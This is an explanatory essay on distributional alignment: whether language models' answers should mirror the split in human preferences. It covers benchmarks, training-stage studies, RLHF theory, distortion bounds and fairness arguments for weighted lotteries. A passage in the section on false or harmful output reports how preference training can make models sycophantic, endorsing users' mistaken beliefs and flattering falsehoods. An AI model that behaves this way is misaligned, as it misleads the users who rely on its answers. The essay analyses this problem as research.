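*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. The score is 100 for a perfect match with people's answers and 0 for a uniform guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues could compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of 13 models. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score when the entropy of people's answers exceeded about 80% of its maximum. With two options, that threshold is a split of roughly 76–24, so a 60–40 question is well inside the range where tuning lowers the score.

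A further analysis attributed a loss of 1.74 points to the tuned models' more concentrated answers and a gain of 6.46 points to everything else, probably including better instruction following. Some of the gain may come from a difference in method, because Hu and colleagues used answer probabilities for the pretrained models but asked the tuned models to state the percentage of people who would choose each option.

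The change matters because a model can state a distribution without following it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts, but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. A higher sampling temperature would not have fixed this. On some of their targets, the top option led the next by more than 14 in log-probability, and getting a 70–30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, while the maximum setting is 2.

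Jang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o 100 OpinionQA questions under 100 personas, each described by age, race, sex, education, income and party. They repeated some pairs of persona and question 50 times, and in 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. Many people with different opinions fit the same short description, though any one of them might also repeat an answer. The combined answers from all the personas had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. Asking the model directly for the population's percentages reduced the distance to 0.22. Using personas drawn from the survey's respondents did not improve on the 0.46.

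Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked three open models to answer as people from different countries. The entropy of people's answers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for their stated percentages, so the stated percentages were somewhat too even. On 37% of questions, the model was most likely to choose a different option from the one it gave the highest percentage. Good stated percentages therefore show that a model knows about a population's views, but distributional alignment concerns the answers it gives.

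Training on survey results can bring a model's answers closer to people's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on the shares of people who chose each OpinionQA answer. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and those shares.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
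| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Training on survey shares, new questions | 0.13 |

The third method chooses the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the correct shares, so it is useful only as a comparison. It helps separate excessive concentration from other errors because temperature cannot change which option is ahead. It removed half of the distance, so concentration probably accounts for no more than half of this model's error. Much of the rest must come from options in the wrong order or with the wrong relative shares.

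Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, which improved its answers on almost every other topic. Training on questions about COVID-19, for instance, especially improved its answers about trust in institutions. But training on OpinionQA made the model less accurate on a general knowledge test. Training on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud* improved its score on that test, but the model then often told only the first half of a joke.

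Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. The newest is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of three commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested in a further experiment. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### How much of the concentration comes from the reward?

Comparisons of a model before and after alignment usually cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training and sometimes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The pattern in SimBench doesn't show which of these is responsible either, because anything that concentrates a model's answers will worsen their match to human answers most where people disagree.

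Some developers release a copy of the model after every training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 on five target distributions, such as a fair coin and a 70–30 split. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined two versions of OLMo-2's successor, Olmo 3 7B. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The preference stage used DPO for all of these models.

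| Stage | OLMo-2, distance from target | Olmo 3 Instruct, change in diversity | Olmo 3 Think, change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.236 | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | −38 | −62 |
| DPO | 0.411 | −23 | −4 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 | −5 | +4 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused about 40% of the increase in OLMo-2's distance, and DPO caused 44%. For Olmo 3, diversity loss is measured in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning caused more than half of the loss in Olmo 3 Instruct, and DPO caused about a third. In Olmo 3 Think, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the loss.

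These shares depend on the order of the stages, because DPO can remove little variety from a model that has already lost most of it. DPO's share also doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from divided human preferences. The Olmo 3 preference data consist largely of pairs in which a stronger model's response counts as better than a weaker model's, so no group of people disagreed about them.

#### Supervised fine-tuning

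Mistral-7B provides a simpler test because, according to its public description, its developers did not use RLHF. Jang and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised its average distance from the targets from 0.20 to 0.45. Llama-3.1-8B, which went through RLHF, had a smaller increase, from 0.19 to 0.34. They also applied different multiples of the change that supervised fine-tuning made to OLMo-2's parameters. The distance rose from 0.317 with the full change to 0.410 with 1.25 times the change, even though no reward was involved.

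Like Spectrum Tuning, ordinary supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its training examples, so a lack of variety in those examples is the more likely cause of the lost diversity. Olmo 3 Think, whose examples came from just two other models, lost 78% of its diversity on the contested questions in PRISM. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model but had examples from more sources, and it recovered some of the variety at the supervised stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data strongly affects when diversity disappears.

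#### A taste for typical text

A reward can also narrow a model's output when people are not divided about the content. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the responses being compared are equally correct. A perfectly fitted reward would include this preference, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

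To see the effect, suppose the reward is a response's quality plus α ln π_ref(y | x), where α measures the taste for typical text. Substituting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(quality/β).

If coffee and tea are equally good answers and the reference policy suggests coffee 60% of the time, then without this taste the trained model would keep that rate. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5⁶ to one, or 92% coffee, even though the annotators would choose the coffee answer only 55% of the time. In an experiment that only compares a model before and after reward training, this would look like the collapse of a real difference in opinion.

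#### The prompt

Some of the concentration depends on how researchers ask the question. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona description between calls, which reduced GPT-4o's distance from the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no such effect. Lake and colleagues found that adding a few example answers to the pretrained model's prompt made its answers more consistent without further training.

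But changing the format did not always restore variety. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 Think from reasoning before it answered, its answers were no more diverse, and its accuracy fell on difficult tasks.

#### Experiments that isolate the reward

Karouzos and colleagues also examined six models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On average, they kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity, so reinforcement learning does not always cause a large loss. But their rewards came mainly from tasks such as mathematics and programming and did not reflect divided preferences. In creative writing, the models kept nearly all their diversity but wrote no better than the pretrained model, which suggests that training had hardly affected this skill.

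The favourite-colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues comes closer to testing the reward argument. They trained a pretrained model only on a reward fitted to divided preferences, and it then nearly always named the majority's colour. The reward step can therefore produce collapse on its own, though the experiment covered only a small model and a single prompt.

Researchers could test the reward argument on a full-sized assistant by training copies of the same supervised model on labels with known splits, such as 51–49, 60–40 and 90–10, using several KL coefficients for each split. The argument predicts how the share of each answer should change with the split and the coefficient, so concentration that stayed the same in every copy would have to have another cause. None of the before-and-after studies used this design, so they do not show how much of the concentration in commercial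 models comes from fitting one reward to divided preferences.

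## Whether a model's output should mirror preference proportions

A developer who can make a model suggest coffee 60% of the time still has to decide whether that is better than always suggesting it. The answer depends mostly on who receives the output and how they use it.

### Arguments for proportional output

Xiao and colleagues want language models to support fair and economically sound decisions, and they object to training that virtually disregards minority preferences. Suppose 40% of people prefer tea and a million people ask a model to suggest a drink. A model that always gives the majority's answer never suggests tea, while a model that matches the preference proportions suggests it about 400,000 times. One-sided answers matter more from a model than from a human adviser. Even if each adviser always says the same thing, people can hear different answers from different advisers, but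 everyone who consults the same one-sided model hears the same answer.

Proportions also matter to anyone who uses a model to learn about a population. Suppose a café owner deciding how much tea to stock asks a model 1,000 times to order as a customer would. A matching model orders tea about 400 times. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the optimal policy chooses coffee 98.3% of the time, so it orders tea about 17 times.

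Kim and colleagues also argue that a maximizing model is unstable, because its answer switches completely when a small measurement error reverses a narrow majority.

### Lotteries as fair treatment

*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarizes John Broome's theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A kidney can't be divided between two patients, so Broome would use a lottery in which each patient's chance of receiving it is proportional to the strength of their claim.

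A related debate concerns a rescuer who can save either one person or five others. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, lists the three most common responses: save the greater number, give both groups an equal chance, or weight the chances by group size. For the drink prompt, these would give coffee in 100%, 50% and 60% of answers. Saunders thinks weighted lotteries have perhaps had the least support, but argues that the objections of T. M. Scanlon and Iwao Hirose do not show that such lotteries are unfair.

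Broome's principle does not obviously lead to 60–40. If every user has an equal claim to a suitable answer, every user should have an equal chance of getting one. A 60–40 model gives coffee drinkers a 60% chance and tea drinkers only 40%, so equal claims seem to require an even split. The 60–40 lottery treats people equally in a different sense, by giving each person the same chance of having their favourite determine the model's suggestion.

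Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the right weights for such lotteries are almost impossible to calculate, and conclude that fairness does not require proportional satisfaction. Preference data do not remove this difficulty, because they show how many people prefer tea, but the strength of a claim could also depend on need or on how much the answer matters to someone.

A useless model can also be fair in Broome's sense. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfect when all candidates receive the same amount of a good, even if they receive none. A model that refused to recommend any drink would meet this standard, so developers need aims besides fairness.

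The analogy to a lottery is weakest where it assumes scarcity. Giving the only kidney to one patient leaves none for anyone else, but a model that suggests tea to one user can still suggest coffee to the next. A lottery is a substitute for satisfying everyone's claims, which a model can often do by asking users what they like. The case for a lottery is stronger when one output has to serve everybody, such as a name for a public building.

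Two other arguments bear on how a developer should run such a lottery. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a deliberately constructed lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one that may be biased. A pretrained model's varied output resembles a natural lottery, with odds that depend on who wrote the training text. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose a lottery are owed both an equal chance beforehand and a result that could easily have gone the other way. A matching model could truthfully tell a tea drinker who gets the coffee answer that it could easily have been tea, though most users would not know that a draw had taken place.

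### What a random draw costs users

Suppose each user has a fixed favourite and is satisfied only if the model suggests it. The model gives one answer and does not know who is asking. If it suggests coffee with probability p, the share of users it satisfies is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

If 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of them. Suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time satisfies 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. This gives tea drinkers a 40% chance of a suitable answer instead of none, but it lowers the chance for coffee drinkers, the larger group, from 100% to 60%.

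A model that matches preference proportions satisfies fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. If the majority's share is q, the difference is (1 − q)(2q − 1) of all users. This is about one percentage point for a 51–49 split, eight points for a 90–10 split, and 12.5 points for a 75–25 split, where the difference is largest.

Differences in how much people care do not make a mixture optimal. If a suitable answer is worth twice as much to tea drinkers, suggesting tea every time gives the highest average.

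But a developer doesn't have to maximize average utility. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which favours broad approval. For example, one response might be worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the product for two people, one from each half, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the more divisive one.

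For the drink prompt, let each person's utility be their chance of a suitable answer. The logarithm of the product, averaged over people, is then

0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 60%. Preference matching therefore maximizes Nash welfare in this example. A developer who cares only about the worst-off group should choose an even split.

| Aim | Best share of coffee | Coffee drinkers satisfied | Tea drinkers satisfied | All users satisfied |
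|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Highest Nash welfare | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer could also guarantee the minority a smaller share. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average welfare while limiting harm to individuals or groups, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features. In the drinks example, guaranteeing tea drinkers a suitable answer at least 25% of the time would lead the model to answer "coffee" 75% of the time and satisfy 55% of users.

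#### When users see more than one answer

The 52% figure assumes the model writes one draft. If the user can instead pick from two independent drafts, a model that matches the preference proportions offers coffee drinkers their favourite 84% of the time and tea drinkers theirs 64% of the time. Overall, 76% of users see a suitable draft, compared with 60% for a model that always suggests coffee.

In fact, 60% coffee is the best possible share for two independent drafts. The share of users who see their favourite at least once is

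0.6[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4(1 − p²),

and its slope, 1.2(1 − p) − 0.8p, is zero at p = 60%. The same calculation gives exact matching for any other split. With three drafts the best share of coffee falls to 55%, because extra drafts make it more useful to cover the less popular answer. Deliberately writing one coffee draft and one tea draft would satisfy everyone, but independent draws are useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

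### Consistency, personalization and compromise

A model that recommends one option 60% of the time and the other 40% will also give different recommendations 48% of the time when a user asks the same question twice. This hardly matters for drinks, but someone deciding whether to accept a job could reasonably lose trust in a model that changes its recommendation when asked again.

A developer could avoid this by drawing one answer for each user and giving that user the same answer every time. Output across all users would still be 60–40, and 52% of users would still be satisfied. However, a tea drinker assigned coffee would always get the wrong answer, and users would lose the advantage of seeing several drafts.

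If the model knows each user's favourite, it can satisfy everyone in this example. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a case with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values only a different one of the responses. Every policy that ignores the user's type has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that gives each type its preferred response has an average of 1. For coffee and tea, personalization would raise satisfaction from 60% to 100%, a much larger gain than any choice of p could offer.

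A clarifying question can have the same effect for users the model knows nothing about. Suppose a suitable recommendation is worth 1 to the user, and the effort of answering reduces that value by c. Asking then gives an average value of 1 − c, which is better than always suggesting coffee if c is below 0.4. With a 95–5 split the limit is 0.05, and the question would probably annoy more people than it helped.

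Personalization is less attractive on political or moral questions. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit it. A model that gave supporters of car-free streets only the arguments in favour might satisfy them but leave them less informed than a random draw would.

Sometimes a compromise is better than either answer. Suppose everyone gives their favourite drink alone a utility of 1, the other drink alone 0, and a pot of each 0.7. Under the 60–40 lottery, coffee drinkers expect 0.6 and tea drinkers 0.4, so both groups would be better off on average with the compromise. Its average utility of 0.7 is also higher than the 0.6 from always suggesting coffee. But a policy that matched people's first choices would never suggest the compromise, because it is nobody's first choice.

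Halpern and colleagues describe systems that look for widely acceptable answers by drafting consensus statements for groups that disagree. This suits a committee that needs a shared text, but the most widely acceptable poem or joke may be bland, and some variety would serve readers better.

### Preferences for false or harmful output

A matching policy gives a minority its share even when the minority is wrong, which is why Xiao and colleagues want matching only on questions of opinion or taste. But the majority can be wrong too, and then maximizing reward does more damage than matching. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses why preference training can make models agree with users' mistaken beliefs. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if responses endorsing the user's belief get a higher average reward than other responses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a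 flattering falsehood to a correction. Without a KL penalty, the reward-maximizing policy gives the falsehood every time, while a matching policy gives it 60% of the time. Matching avoids amplifying the bias but still produces the falsehood far too often.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated preferences as a target altogether in their workshop paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They note that typical respondents in high-income countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and that people say they want accuracy but reward answers that feel right. They would train models for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. A model could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial.

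Kazeev and Phan accept different answers to legitimate value questions if the answers meet this floor. They want models to present a range of reasonable positions or adapt to a chosen perspective. They do not endorse matching a population's proportions, but their floor allows it. Both drinks are acceptable answers, so the floor does not determine how often the model should suggest each. A developer could first exclude false and harmful responses, then match preferences among the rest.

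This solution depends on who decides what to exclude. An answer's accuracy can be checked against outside evidence, but whether it is harmful is often part of the disagreement. Kazeev and Phan also acknowledge that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and say that a developer can then only obey or leave the market.

Other critics think preferences are the wrong target for alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. They propose aligning AI systems with standards that the affected people negotiate. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of the 94 alignment papers they examined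 did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

If these critics are right, a model does not become better aligned just by matching a 60–40 split in preferences more closely. A labeler's choice between two texts may reflect a quick reaction rather than a considered value. People negotiating standards could still agree on proportional output for some purposes, such as recommending music, but their agreement would justify it rather than the observed split.

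### What results about average utility add

Economists and computer scientists use *distortion* to measure how much average utility is lost because comparisons do not show how strongly people feel. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the policy could provide only half of the achievable utility.

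Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry noise:

P(a person prefers y to z) = σ(η[u(y) − u(z)]).

Here η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the KL coefficient.) If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

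D = (η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

even with unlimited data, once there are many possible responses.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion anyone can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse because they hide how strongly people feel. When η is small, people choose a slightly better response only slightly more often than a worse one, so how often they choose it reflects how strongly they prefer it. When η is very large, a person who barely prefers coffee and one who loves it both choose it every time.

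The proof uses a population with a hidden, enthusiastic minority. In an example with η = 5, about 20% of people value tea at 1 and all other drinks at 0, while everyone else values tea at 0 and every other drink at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the comparisons don't distinguish tea from the other drinks, even though tea has an average utility of 0.20 and each other drink only 0.08.

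#### Why two analyses of RLHF reach different verdicts

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion, D, for every reference policy and every limit on the KL divergence. RLHF without a KL penalty does somewhat worse, with a distortion of at most D² and, for large η, at least about η, which is twice the NLHF figure.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In an example with η = 10, nearly everyone values water at 1, coffee at 0.1 and tea at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only tea. The reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often and water almost never, so under the KL limit, training can shift the policy freely between coffee and tea but not to water.

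Now suppose almost all comparisons involve water. Coffee and tea both nearly always lose to it, but because of the few tea enthusiasts, tea wins slightly more often, in 0.025% of comparisons compared with 0.022% for coffee. Tea therefore gets a higher reward, and the policy suggests it almost every time. The average utility is about 0.0002, whereas suggesting coffee would have given 0.1, or 500 times as much.

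This failure requires water to appear about 21,000 times as often as coffee or tea in the comparisons, even though the reference policy hardly ever suggests water. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. If the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. If the distributions differ, the distortion grows roughly as η × B in a representative range of KL penalties, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The paper's lay summary concludes that diverse user preferences alone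 do not usually cause RLHF to break down.

The two papers are compatible because their assumptions differ. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the data and the reference policy, while Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards. Labelling responses from the reference policy or a similar model is closer to the favourable case of limited mismatch than using a public dataset of other models' responses.

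Neither paper shows that a model's output should be proportional to people's preferences. Oko and colleagues' favourable verdict is about average utility, so it does not contradict the finding that RLHF can ignore a minority.

#### How matching performs by the same measure

Whether matching raises or lowers average utility depends on why people's choices differ. Suppose everyone values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 but chooses so carelessly that they pick coffee over tea only 60% of the time. Always suggesting coffee gives an average utility of 1, which is 1.67 times the 0.6 that matching gives. If the menu adds eight more worthless drinks, each as likely as tea to be picked over coffee, matching suggests coffee only 14% of the time and the ratio rises to 7.

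Now suppose that people always choose their favourite, but the 60% who prefer coffee value it at only 0.01, while the other 40% value tea at 1. Always suggesting tea gives an average utility of 0.4. Always suggesting coffee gives 0.006, which is 67 times lower. Matching the proportions gives 0.164, which is only 2.4 times lower, because a policy that suggests the best answer 40% of the time gets at least 40% of the achievable utility.

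A mixture is therefore a useful hedge when the developer does not know how strongly each group feels, but it only makes the output worse when the split is just noise. The developer cannot tell from single verdicts which situation applies.

#### Guarantees for groups

A good average for the whole population can hide poor results for some groups. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that uses known group memberships to give users different policies. It learns from one comparison per person, and with enough data each group gets at least 1/D of the utility that the best single policy for that group would provide. Groups can overlap, so one user can be both a parent and a coffee expert. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

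They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different personas. They generated the comparisons from the ratings. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

| Policy | Coffee ratings | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different policies for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
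| NLHF, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing uniformly at random served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. NLHF raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. For the question about the sky, choosing at random did much worse, partly because two of the six answers were false. Choosing at random does not match preferences, but the results suggest that spreading output widely is safer for matters of taste than for questions of fact.

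These guarantees require information about users that is related to their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that without such information, no method can improve on D in the worst case. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement, after looking at some of the data, so the size of the improvement may differ for other groups.

### Which uses call for proportional output

For questions of fact, a model should give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and state its uncertainty. If it assigns 60% to one answer and 40% to another, choosing between them at random in those proportions would make it right 52% of the time, instead of 60% if it always gave the first. The user would also learn more from "probably A, but possibly B" than from a randomly chosen answer with no explanation.

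A model advising one person should tailor its answer to that person, using what it knows about them or asking if the answer matters enough to justify a question. When it cannot find out, the majority's answer is a reasonable default if a wrong answer would harm everyone about equally. If a minority would suffer much more from the wrong answer, as with a recipe that might contain an allergen, the model should protect the minority, however small.

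Variety is useful in creative work, especially when users ask for several drafts or many people use the same model. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling from a mixture of policies here, so that the model doesn't keep repeating a few high-reward responses. The proportions don't need to match anyone's preferences exactly. A writer who asks for ten story ideas would probably prefer ten different ones to a list that includes six versions of the most popular idea.

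Simulating a population is the clearest case for proportional output, because a simulation with the wrong proportions is inaccurate. The developer has to specify the population and check the model's output against data from it. A user who only needs the totals is better off asking for percentages, because models often state percentages more accurately than they reproduce them through sampling. Sampling is necessary when the simulated people have to act separately, as customers or voters would.

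On contested public questions, one response can usually describe several positions and how much support each has, so every reader learns what the minority thinks. If the model instead chose one side at random to match a 60–40 split in opinion, each reader would see only one case, and most would see the majority's. Proportions still matter within the answer, since giving equal space to a view held by 2% of people could mislead readers about its support. Choosing at random is more defensible when the model has to produce one position and cannot explain the alternatives, but even then it should tell the user that it chose at random.
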